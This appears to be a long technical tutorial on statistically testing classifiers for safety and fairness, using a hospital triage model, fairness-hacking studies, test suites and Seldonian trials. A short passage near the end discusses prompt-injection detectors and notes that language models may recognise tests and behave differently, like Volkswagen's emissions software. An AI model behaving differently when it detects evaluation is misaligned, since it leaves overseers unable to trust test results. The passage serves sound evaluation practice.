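The theorem doesn't cover the accuracy figure. If five passing models all had a true accuracy of 84%, the highest-scoring one would typically reach about 85% on 2,000 records by chance. The hospital should expect the chosen model to be slightly less accurate in use than its score on those records.

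### Testing in a fixed order

The developers can avoid the correction if they know in advance which candidates are most likely to pass. They write down an order, test each candidate in turn at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. They can release any candidate that passed before then. Statisticians call this fixed sequence testing.

This works because the procedure can pass a bad model only if it reaches the first bad candidate in the order and passes it, which happens with probability at most δ. Bad candidates further down don't add to the risk, because the hospital tests them only if the first bad one has passed. The developers can therefore make the list as long as they like.

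Decision thresholds have a natural order, because lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of misses. Suppose the developers take one trained model and test five thresholds, starting with the lowest:

| Threshold | Misses among 600 | Bound on referral gap (points) | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 4.8 | 66% | Pass |
| 0.15 | 11 | 5.9 | 74% | Pass |
| 0.20 | 15 | 6.8 | 80% | Pass |
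| 0.25 | 19 | 7.7 | 84% | Pass |
| 0.30 | 26 | 8.3 | 87% | Fail, stop |

The developers can release the model with a threshold of 0.25. Under a Bonferroni correction, they could accept at most 17 misses, so they would have to use 0.20 and lose four points of accuracy.

However, an early failure ends the testing, even if a later candidate would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, and divide δ by the number of starts rather than the number of candidates. With four starts, the hospital could accept up to 18 misses, however many candidates followed each start. In a more general version, called sequential graphical testing, each candidate begins with a share of δ. When one passes, its share moves to other candidates under rules the developers set in advance.

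A fixed order also solves the hospital's problem of choosing among its first five candidates, where the more accurate ones were less likely to pass. If the hospital tested candidates 5, 4 and 2 in that order, it would have the same chance, over 95%, of being able to release at least candidate 5 (81% accurate) as if it tested candidate 5 alone. It would also have at least an 80% chance of being able to release candidate 4 (84% accurate) and up to a 40% chance for candidate 2 (86% accurate), without using more data.

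### Learning the order from separate data

With several settings to adjust, the candidates may have no obvious order. Ten values for each of three settings make 1,000 candidates, and the Bonferroni correction would then allow only 11 misses among the 600 urgent patients.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use one set of data to find a good order and another to run the tests:

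1. On the first set, measure every candidate and drop the dominated ones, meaning those that another candidate equals or beats in every respect. The rest form the Pareto frontier.
2. Still on the first set, compute each remaining candidate's p-value for every constraint, and keep the largest.
3. Sort the candidates by this number, smallest first, so that those most likely to pass come first.
4. On the second set, test them in that order and stop at the first failure.

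The method has been applied to language models that can save computing time by skipping layers, dropping parts of the input or switching off some components. How each of these affects accuracy depends on the others, so a good order is hard to guess.

The method normally splits the calibration data, which correspond to the hospital's safety data. The hospital doesn't need to split its safety data if its developers have held back some of the 8,000 candidate records, because they can use those to find the order. If they have compared models on these records too often, the order may be poor, and the hospital will get NSF more often than necessary. The failure probability will still be at most δ, because the order doesn't depend on the safety data.

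Pareto Testing suits a hospital that has many candidate classifiers and some spare candidate records. If only one classifier is good, testing it alone is just as effective and easier to explain.

### Retrying after a failure

The most tempting way to break these rules is to retrain after an NSF result and test the new model on the same safety data. Fixed sequence testing can use the full δ for each test because it continues only after a pass, but here testing continues only after a failure. Two attempts with δ = 5% each can therefore produce a bad model up to 10% of the time.

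The problem gets worse if the developers study the failure. Suppose a candidate misses 45 of the 600 urgent patients, and the developers look up those 45 records and adjust the model until it catches most of them. The new model might miss only 18 of the same 600 patients and pass, even though it still misses 7% of new urgent patients. The developers have in effect trained on the safety data, and correcting for two tests doesn't fix that.

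Fresh safety data are the cleanest remedy, because developers can't tailor a model to the patients it will be tested on. But the hospital has to wait for another 2,000 patients and for doctors to judge each case. Fresh data also don't stop a bad model from eventually passing by luck. If twenty bad candidates are each tested on a fresh sample, the tests are independent, and at least one candidate passes 64% of the time. A hospital that plans to keep testing until something passes should therefore divide δ among its attempts. It could use 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second, and keep halving, so that the total never exceeds 0.05.

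The hospital can also plan for a second attempt on the same data. Before opening the safety data, it gives each attempt a δ of 0.025 and records this in a log. Someone outside the development team then runs the test and tells the developers only "pass" or "NSF". Splitting δ this way lowers the number of misses allowed per attempt only from 20 to 19. A model with a true miss rate of 3% would pass the miss test 65% of the time on a given attempt, compared with 73% at the full δ.

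Telling the developers less about the first test keeps the correction for multiple candidates smaller. If they learn only that the first candidate failed, only one second candidate is possible, so the correction from Boole's inequality has to cover just two models. If they also learn the number of misses, they could respond to each of the hundreds of possible results with a different model, and the correction would have to cover all those models.

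A reusable holdout lets developers see more than whether a model passed or failed. Software computes each figure on both the candidate data and the safety data. When the two roughly agree, it returns the candidate figure, which reveals almost nothing about the safety data. When they disagree, it returns the safety figure with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The noise hides small differences, so the method works best with large data sets. With only 600 urgent patients, the hospital would do better to tune its models on held-back candidate records and save the safety data for the final test.

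### Choosing the result instead of the model

An outsider usually can't tell how many tests a developer ran. A developer who tests 20 versions of a classifier and reports only the one that passed can produce the same document as a developer who tested only one.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, use the term "discrimination-hacking", or D-hacking, for selecting models because they look fair on a particular sample. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental. Meding and Hagendorff describe a different practice, in which a developer searches through fairness measures or attributes. In D-hacking, the measure can stay the same.

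To demonstrate it, they trained four types of model on mortgage records from Boston, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in positive decisions between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data. The table shows the average gap on the test data, in percentage points, and the gap on the split where logistic regression did best:

| Model | Average of ten splits | Best split for logistic regression |
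|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the least fair on average, but it would have looked the fairest to anyone who saw only its best split. Its accuracy was 92.3% on average and 92.6% on that split, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On a German credit data set, it was again the least fair on average, with a gap of 9.2 points, but the gap on its best split was 0.8 points.

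Black and colleagues trained a new model for each split, so part of this variation may come from real differences between the models. Either way, a result from one favourable split is weak evidence of how a type of model usually behaves. The hospital can avoid the problem by drawing its safety data once, with a random seed that it records before training.

Automated training software makes it easy to search for a model that gives a desired result. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that an automated pipeline can search through models with similar predictive performance for one whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. The paper is about explanations of a model's decisions, but developers could use the same kind of search to find a favourable fairness result.

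Black and colleagues recommend that developers record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, register their testing plan in advance, and report confidence intervals for fairness as they would for accuracy. They also suggest that regulators test models on data that developers have never seen. Developers have overfit to hidden test sets in the past by submitting many models, so Black and colleagues suggest replacing the hidden data regularly or using several sets. These measures take time and money, and the record of analyses helps only if someone can check that it is complete.

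### The case for searching for a fairer model

There is also a strong argument for trying more models. Equally accurate models can differ in how they treat groups, so a developer who stops at the first accurate one may cause a disparity that was easy to avoid.

American disparate-impact law contains a version of this argument. A lender can defend a policy that has a disparate impact by showing that it serves a legitimate business goal. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, which is a policy that serves the goal equally well with a smaller disparity. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that simply wants to treat its patients fairly.

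In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested how well a simple search works. For each search method, they trained 10,000 models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They then drew up to 100 of these models, chose the one with the smallest gap in positive decisions on a separate evaluation set, and measured it on test data. They repeated this selection and measurement 2,000 times.

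On American income data, the model chosen by the search had a smaller gap than the average model, by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression, and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The chosen random forests also did slightly better on the researchers' utility score, which rewards true positives and penalises false ones, while logistic regression did slightly worse. The search produced no significant improvement on a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny.

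The researchers also checked how often the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test data. A random pick from the 100 models would be right 1% of the time. On the income data, the search found the right model 30% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of model and search. On the German data, it did so only 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, which is little better than guessing. This suggests that a search is worth the effort when there are enough evaluation data to tell the models apart.

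Companies sometimes object that a fairer model must be less accurate. Laufer and colleagues show that this is necessarily true only for very accurate models. They measure utility as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of false positives. A rule with equal positive rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is at most

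U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who do and don't belong in the positive class, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' base rates, with BR₁ higher than BR₂.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients in each group, where 50% of group A and 30% of group B are urgent, setting λ to 1 gives a U* of 1 − 0.83 × 0.2, or about 0.83. A model that misses 5% of urgent patients and refers 20% of the others has a utility of 0.75, so some rule equalizes referral rates without losing utility. But the proof assumes that the rule can use every patient's true label. A real model that has only pulse, blood pressure, age and complaint may perform much worse than that rule. The result therefore rebuts the claim that a fairer alternative is mathematically impossible, but it does not show that developers could train one.

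### Proving that the alternative is fairer

Searching many models for the smallest gap can select one whose gap is small only by luck, and this causes trouble in court. Laufer and colleagues point out that if no two applicants are identical, it is always possible to construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one data set and has no disparity on another. For example, a rule could approve only the people who repaid in the lender's old records, and approve everyone who applied later. This rule would score perfectly on both measures but be useless to the lender.

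They conclude that measurements on existing data can't define a less discriminatory alternative. A court has to judge whether the model can reasonably be expected to do as well on new people, partly by asking whether it is much more complex than the original. They also note that a court has no held-out data. A plaintiff who has seen the lender's later applicants could choose, with hindsight, between two models that looked identical when the lender built its own. Either side could therefore engage in D-hacking. A sample that neither side had seen would help, although loan outcomes can take years to appear and lenders often see them only for the people they approved.

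*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether any alternative to a company's model is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test does not require picking a single winner from a search. Its null hypothesis is that no such alternative exists. With little data the test will often fail to reject that hypothesis, and the company should not treat this as proof that its model is the fairest available.

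Black and colleagues want developers to record everything they tried, but some legal scholars have suggested penalising firms that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues advise against such penalties, because even developers who search honestly often pass over the model that later turns out to be fairest. They seem right, because developers have a reason to search less or to leave things out of the log if a complete one can be used against their company.

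The hospital can avoid these disputes by searching only on its candidate data. It can then use the safety test to check whether the new model has a smaller referral gap than the present one, but small improvements are hard to confirm. If the two models disagree about 10% of patients in each group and the test has 1,000 records per group, the measured gap must shrink by at least 2.3 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The hospital would need about 15,000 records per group for a reduction of 0.6 points, the smallest that Laufer and colleagues found on the income data.

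## Building a test suite for cases a random sample misses

Even a large random sample may contain very few patients with a particular rare emergency. If one urgent patient in 200 is having a heart attack without chest pain, the 600 urgent cases in the hospital's safety data would include about three such patients, with a 5% chance of including none. The safety test allows 20 misses, so a model could miss every heart attack of this kind and still pass.

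The miss limit applies to the share of all urgent patients whom the model misses, and a random sample is the right way to estimate that share. To learn whether the model recognises one unusual kind of heart attack, the staff have to search for such cases or write their own. These cases form a test suite.

### What 300 passes can show

If a model fails on a share p of a population, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the exact binomial bound for a model with no failures:

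p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, p is 0.99%. A model that passes 300 random cases without a failure therefore has a failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of cases. A single failure raises the number needed by more than half:

| Bound on the failure rate | Random cases needed, no failures | Random cases needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
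| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To bound its miss rate at 0.1%, the hospital would need 2,995 urgent patients. Since 30% of its patients are urgent, it would have to hold out about 10,000 records, which is all it has.

Suppose the staff write 300 cases themselves and the model passes them all. The formula would again give 1%, but that figure wouldn't describe any group of patients. The staff might have written 300 easy cases, or 60 versions each of five situations. If the model failed 30 of them, that wouldn't mean it fails on 10% of patients, because the staff were looking for hard cases.

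How people choose test cases can greatly change the rates they measure. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under its own moderation rules and judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky had already moderated. If a classifier caught 90% of unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, about 99% of its flags would be correct among the moderated posts, but only about 33% among the random ones.

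A test suite is better than a random sample at showing whether a particular fault exists. One failure proves that the model can make that mistake, but doesn't show how often it will. A pass shows that the model handles that case and is some evidence that it handles similar ones.

The hospital can also combine the two methods by choosing a group and then sampling at random within it. For example, it could draw 300 random records from urgent patients who arrived unconscious. If the model missed none of them, the hospital could put an upper bound of 1% on the model's miss rate for that group.

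### Pairs that differ in one attribute

One way to look for discrimination is to run the same case twice, changing only a protected attribute such as gender. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, describe a tool called Themis that generates such pairs automatically:

1. The user lists the input fields and their possible values.
2. Themis fills in every field at random and runs the software.
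3. It changes the protected attribute to each of its other values, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the decision changes.
4. It repeats this with new random inputs until the margin of error is small enough.

The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs whose decision changes. Themis only checks whether two decisions match, so it doesn't need labels and can find discrimination even when the recorded labels are biased.

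Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of software for predicting income or credit risk. One was the decision tree mentioned earlier, which had a causal discrimination score for gender of over 11%. It would have easily passed a demographic parity test, because its rates of positive decisions for men and women differed by just 0.52 percentage points. Changing a person's gender altered decisions in both directions, and these changes nearly cancelled out.

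Themis gives every combination of values the same chance of being sampled, so its percentages are shares of possible inputs, and a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Users can supply their own cases instead, but Themis then reports no confidence level because it can't determine how well those cases represent real use.

The margin of error has the same weakness as the Student's t bound. It is zero if no decision has changed, however few inputs Themis has tried. The rule of thumb for random cases is safer here. By that rule, 300 inputs without a change put the share of changed decisions below 1%.

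Some pairs describe people who could hardly exist. Changing an applicant's age from 60 to 19, for example, might leave him with 35 years of work experience. The triage model has a different problem, because it never receives the patient's group. Swapping the group can't change its decision, so it would pass this test even if it treated the groups very differently. The staff need to vary an input that carries information about the group, such as the wording of the main complaint.

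### Rules that connect several inputs

Staff may not know the right answer for a case but still know how the answers for two cases should relate. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduces NOMOS, a language for writing these relationships as rules. Each rule specifies which inputs to compare, how to run the model on them, and what must be true of the results. Software then generates thousands of tests from the rule.

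Triage staff might write a rule that raising a patient's pulse must never change the decision from "urgent" to "not urgent". This rule would be wrong for a patient with a pulse of 35, who is in danger and would be better off at 70. NOMOS supports preconditions, so the staff could restrict the rule to adults whose pulse is already 100 or more.

Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 rules for models that handled criminal records, credit applications, images, speech, hotel reviews and two simulated control tasks. They ran 5,000 tests per rule and found violations of 26 of the rules. One rule required that a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending should not fall when the number of misdemeanours rises. A neural network violated this rule in about 620 distinct tests on average, while a decision tree trained on the same data never did. The two models had similar accuracy, 74% and 72%.

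The other six rules held in every test, but for four of them the models almost never used the information the rule was about. A triage model that ignored pulse would also pass every test of the pulse rule, so the staff should add a case in which a change in pulse ought to change the decision.

### Six cases for the triage model

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario, from test data that cover enough situations and were not used in training. The hospital can start by listing situations in which a wrong decision would do serious harm. Incident reports, complaints and experienced nurses are good sources. The hospital can also add cases with extreme values and blank fields, which often expose mistakes in software.

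For each case, two doctors should independently write down the right answer and the reason for it before anyone runs the model. Here are six examples:

| Case | Right answer | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A 58-year-old with pulse 105 and blood pressure 95/60. The complaint reads "chest pain" in one version and "pain in chest, via interpreter" in the other. | The same decision twice | The model reacts to wording that is more common in one patient group. |
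| 2. A 40-year-old with a fever and blood pressure 118/75. The pulse is 110 in one version and 140 in the other. | If urgent at 110, also urgent at 140 | The model has probably learned a chance pattern from the few patients with a very fast pulse. |
| 3. A three-month-old with pulse 70 and blood pressure 75/45 who won't feed. | Urgent | The model applies adult standards to babies, for whom this pulse is dangerously slow. |
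| 4. A 78-year-old with pulse 84, blood pressure 130/75 and "sudden tiredness and sweating". | Urgent | The model doesn't recognise a possible heart attack unless the nurse enters chest pain. |
| 5. An unconscious patient of unknown age with pulse 50, blood pressure 85/50 and no complaint entered. | Urgent | The software may be filling the blanks with typical values that make the patient look healthier. |
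| 6. A 35-year-old with pulse 72 and blood pressure 120/78. The complaint reads "repeat prescription, no chest pain". | Not urgent | The model picks up "chest pain" and ignores the "no". |

The sixth case also catches a model that marks everyone urgent, which would pass the other five.

The model could pass case 4 and still miss the same illness in a 71-year-old whose complaint includes the word "exhausted". The staff should therefore write perhaps twenty versions of each case, with different ages, readings and wording. If the model fails only some of them, the pattern can help the developers find the cause. All twenty versions test one situation, so passing them shouldn't count as twenty independent successes.

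The hospital should decide in advance which failures will block a release. It should run the suite before opening the safety data, so that developers can fix a fault and try again without using up those data. Adding the suite can't raise the failure probability above δ, because it can only stop models that the hospital would otherwise have released.

### What a formal proof of fairness assumes

Some researchers have tried to prove fairness mathematically instead of testing individual cases. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues built a tool for this, FairSquare (*Quantifying Program Bias*, 2017). It needs the classifier's code and a population model, a program that generates imaginary people with specified characteristics.

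FairSquare treats each characteristic as a dimension, so the people who receive a positive decision fill a region of space. It fits boxes into that region. The probability that a random person falls in a box is easy to calculate, so the boxes give a lower bound on the probability of a positive decision. Doing the same for the negative decision gives an upper bound. FairSquare adds boxes until the bounds show whether the ratio between two groups' rates of positive decisions is above or below the limit.

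The researchers tested 13 classifiers, each with three population models. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. It ran out of time on some of the others, including a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units, which is tiny by modern standards.

A decision tree can be correctly proved fair under one population model and unfair under another. One small tree for predicting income met the fairness limit when the model treated people's characteristics as unrelated. It broke the limit when the model included correlations between them, even though the tree never used a person's sex.

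Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, handled much larger classifiers with a tool named VeriFair. It draws simulated people from the population model, runs the classifier on them, and keeps drawing until its answer reaches the confidence the user requested. It doesn't need access to the classifier's code.

The researchers tested VeriFair on neural networks with about 16 million parameters. The classifier had to recognise sketches of dogs generated by a second network. With an error probability of one in ten billion, VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to reject the claim that the classifier recognised foreign sketches at least 85% as often as American ones. The actual figure was about 59%. When the researchers set the threshold almost exactly at that figure, VeriFair had not reached a decision after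 96 hours.

VeriFair can achieve an error probability of one in ten billion, compared with the hospital's 5%, because it can generate as many imaginary people as it needs. The hospital has only 2,000 real safety records. At VeriFair's level of confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would add about 15 percentage points to the measured referral gap. The hospital could fit a population model to its records and generate a million imaginary patients, but they would contain no more information about its real patients than the records did. VeriFair's error probability doesn't cover mistakes in the population model.

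*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) argues for population models because a given data set may not represent the people a classifier will judge. It suggests that a government agency could publish such a model, based for example on census data. That could work for hiring or lending, but a census doesn't record the pulse and blood pressure of people who arrive at an emergency department.

A proof can still be useful when the population is well understood, or when a developer wants to know how a classifier would behave on several plausible populations. Like the safety test, these fairness proofs concern averages over groups. Bastani and colleagues note that their method can't show that a classifier resists deliberately misleading inputs, because that requires searching for the worst case. The hospital would still need to check whether its model recognises a heart attack without chest pain.

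### When the definition is a written policy

Websites and AI companies use classifiers to find harmful content, and the policy that defines "harmful" is often several pages of ordinary prose. Traditionally, people used the policy to label thousands of examples, and developers trained a classifier on them without giving it the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two language models that take both the policy and the content as input, then give a decision and their reasoning, so a website can change its policy without retraining the model.

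The testing method from earlier sections can still work. Experts apply the policy to a random sample of posts, and their decisions become the labels. A website could then require, for example, that the classifier miss at most 5% of the posts the experts labeled harmful. The policy text has to count as part of the candidate, because rewording it can change the classifier's decisions. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and changes only the policy, so any difference in the results comes from the text. If developers reword a policy after seeing the safety results, they have a new candidate and need new safety data.

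OpenAI measured agreement with written policies in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In its internal test, it gave a model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy:

| Model | Exact agreement under all policies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
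| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

The model could score 46.3% and still be right about most individual policies. If there were five policies and its errors were independent, it would need to be right about 86% of the time on each to get all five right in 46.3% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or test cases, so readers can't calculate the actual accuracy per policy or its margin of error. Readers can use the figures to compare the models, but not to estimate how many harmful posts a model would miss on a website.

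The company also tested the models on two public data sets. On one that it released in 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that are flagged. A model with 75% precision and 93% recall gets about this score, and so does a model with 93% precision and 75% recall. The first misses 7% of harmful posts and the second misses 25%, so website operators who want to limit misses need to see precision and recall separately.

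On the other public set, ToxicChat, the two models scored 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI gave them a short prompt adapted from its own policies, but the labels came with the data set. A disagreement between a model and a label could therefore mean that the model misapplied the prompt, or that the prompt and the original labellers defined harm differently. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models.

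A test suite can check individual parts of a policy. If a policy bans insults but allows people to quote them in a complaint, the suite should include the same insult in both contexts. Developers can also reverse one rule in the policy and run the same post again. If the decision stays the same when it should change, the model is probably applying a built-in standard of harm instead of the policy.

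A test suite's reference answers can become outdated when the policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) used a benchmark of social media posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had labelled. A policy revision changed the right answer for 10,000 posts, so a classifier that had matched every old label would now be wrong on 20% of the benchmark. Each reference answer should therefore be stored with the version of the policy it follows.

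### When a passed suite is misleading

The simplest problem is that the test cases may have been in the model's training data. *GuardNet* (2026) compared detectors for prompt injections, which are hidden or deceptive instructions meant to take control of a language model. An existing detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, which the paper takes as evidence of memorisation. GuardNet's own detector was nearly perfect on a partly leaked set, but its AUROC was 0.747 on 200 examples that were new to all the detectors. The new examples may also have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

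A model can do better on a test case if it was trained on a near-duplicate, so removing exact copies isn't enough. For example, a nurse might base a case on a memorable patient whose record is among the 8,000 that the developers used for training. The hospital should find the training records closest to each case and rewrite the case if it matches one too closely. For text, software can search for long shared phrases, and a person can check the most similar pairs for paraphrases.

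Developers can also tune a model to the suite without copying any cases. Repeatedly fixing failures and rerunning the suite makes the model better at those cases, but not necessarily at similar ones. Training on failures can still help. When Christakis and colleagues added failed cases to the training of a simulated moon lander, the best version had fewer violations in 8 of 10 runs. To check whether a fix works more widely, the hospital should keep some versions of each case hidden from the developers and write new ones for each release.

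Old suites can also become too easy. OpenAI says its recent models do so well on its standard test of harmful chat responses that the test no longer gives a useful signal. On requests for advice about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b avoided unsafe responses 99.1% of the time in the old test but only 67.4% in a newer one. OpenAI made the newer test harder on purpose and doesn't intend these models for chat, so neither figure estimates how often they would respond unsafely in normal use.

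Reference answers can be wrong too. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two researchers labelled each post independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.813. If half the posts were unsafe, they would have disagreed on about 9% of all posts. This is good agreement for such a task, but the remaining disagreement makes a difference of two or three points between classifiers hard to interpret.

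If 15 of 300 reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that scores 100% has reproduced all 15 errors, which suggests it saw the answers or its developers tuned it to them. Labellers and models can also share a mistake. OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching correct judgements by human experts. If the same experts label a test, the test won't reveal any misreading of the policy that the model learned from them.

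Automated graders add their own errors. OpenAI used language models to judge whether the chat responses were unsafe, which is much faster than asking people. If a grader catches only 80% of unsafe responses and finds none in a random sample of 2,995, the bound on the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Graders can also raise false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, 3,000 responses will contain about 3 unsafe ones and produce about 30 false alarms. People should check a random sample of the responses that the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

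A model may also behave differently if it can detect a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. A simple triage classifier wouldn't do this unless somebody programmed it to, but invented cases can still differ from real ones. If every invented case has a round number for blood pressure and a neatly spelled complaint, the model may do better on them than on a nurse's hurried notes.

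Language models can detect more cues that they are being tested. They may have read descriptions of safety tests during training, and a tidy, obviously dangerous request can resemble a test. Developers can look for mentions of testing in the reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard produces. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include made-up content, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

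A better check again uses pairs. Developers can pick 300 real posts at random and give the classifier two versions of each, one as it would arrive in normal use and one in the style of the test suite. If the decision often changes between versions, the suite's results are a poor guide to how the classifier will behave in use.

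## How well the procedure worked in published trials

A safety test checks one model, so to check whether the procedure's guarantee holds, researchers have to run the whole procedure many times in a setting where they know the true rates. They can use a simulator, or set aside a large pool of records and treat the rates in that pool as the true ones. They then count how often the procedure returned a model and how often that model broke the constraint, and measure how accurate it was.

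The number of runs limits what a clean record can prove. The formula for a model that passes n random cases, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also applies to n independent runs of the procedure without a failure:

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

### Predicting students' grades

In their first trial on real data, Thomas and colleagues used the 43,303 Brazilian student records to test regression algorithms. The algorithms predicted each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance-exam scores. The researchers measured discrimination as the difference between the average prediction errors for women and for men, and allowed a difference of at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

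| Method | Gap in average error (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Line with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Line with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian line | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian line with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian line with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. A gap of more than a quarter of a grade point is large here because most students' grades are near the top of the scale.

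The penalty worked at λ = 1 but had almost no effect at λ = 0.1. The researchers judged from the spread of the results that even at λ = 1, the gap would exceed 0.05 more than 5% of the time. With the safety test added, both values of λ gave acceptable models.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned "No Solution Found" (NSF), although it trained on only a fifth of the students. Its squared errors were slightly larger than those of the standard methods. The constraint balanced the average errors for men and women, but it did not improve the predictions for every student.

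This trial provides little evidence of how often the algorithm fails. The researchers trained on all students but one, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student. Any two of the 43,303 training sets therefore shared all but one of their records, so the runs were close to a single run repeated many times.

### Five definitions of fairness

The classification trial measured the failure rate more directly. Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random training sets from the same student records for each combination of the five fairness definitions and a range of training-set sizes. They checked the resulting classifiers on a larger sample of the remaining students. They tested two versions of their algorithm, one using Hoeffding's inequality and the other Student's t, both with δ = 0.05.

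They compared these with several standard ways of training a linear classifier and with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between group membership and the model's output. The researchers ran Fairness Constraints at three settings for all five definitions, and Fairlearn at three settings for three of them.

Both versions of the Seldonian algorithm stayed below a 5% failure rate for every definition and every amount of data. The standard classifiers usually violated the limits, however much data they had. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each satisfied some definitions and violated others. With small training sets, both methods often returned classifiers that were unfair even under the definitions the methods were built for.

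The comparison was somewhat uneven. The Fairlearn code covered only two of the five definitions, so the researchers made it enforce equalized odds as a substitute for the other three. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. More importantly, neither method could return NSF, whereas a Seldonian algorithm could do so to avoid failure when the training set was small.

The trial is therefore good evidence for having a safety test and the option to return no classifier, but it doesn't show that Seldonian training is better. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a Seldonian algorithm could use Fairlearn as a component. Running the same safety test on Fairlearn's classifiers would have shown how much of the benefit came from the test alone.

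When data were scarce, the Seldonian algorithms had low failure rates but often returned No Solution Found (NSF), and in some cases their accuracy was low. With enough data, they consistently returned classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. These results come from one set of students and one choice of tolerances, and stricter tolerances would have required more data.

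### Insulin doses in a simulator

For the insulin trial, Thomas and colleagues used T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early testing of diabetes treatments. The simulated patient ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. Before each meal, a bolus calculator worked out the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

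CF and CR are settings that a doctor must adjust for each patient. If CR is too small, the patient injects too much insulin and blood sugar falls too low. The trial started with a doctor's plausible guess of a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15, and it used a random pair of settings from these ranges each day. The algorithm could then keep the doctor's ranges or switch to one of 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area.

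The researchers had only 27 candidates, so they did not need to split the data. They tested every candidate on the same days and corrected for multiple tests with Boole's inequality. They computed 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the current policy, so each bound used a δ of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018.

The evidence for each candidate came from the days whose settings happened to fall inside its range. After a month, that would be only seven or eight days. To reduce noise, the researchers also used predictions from a second simulated patient who responded similarly but not identically.

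The experiment used 200 trials for each amount of data. The baseline was the same algorithm without the safety constraint, so this comparison isolates the effect of the constraint better than the one with Fairlearn. The unconstrained algorithm chose the settings with the best estimated score, which already penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high blood sugar. When it had few days of data, it still often chose settings that made low blood sugar worse.

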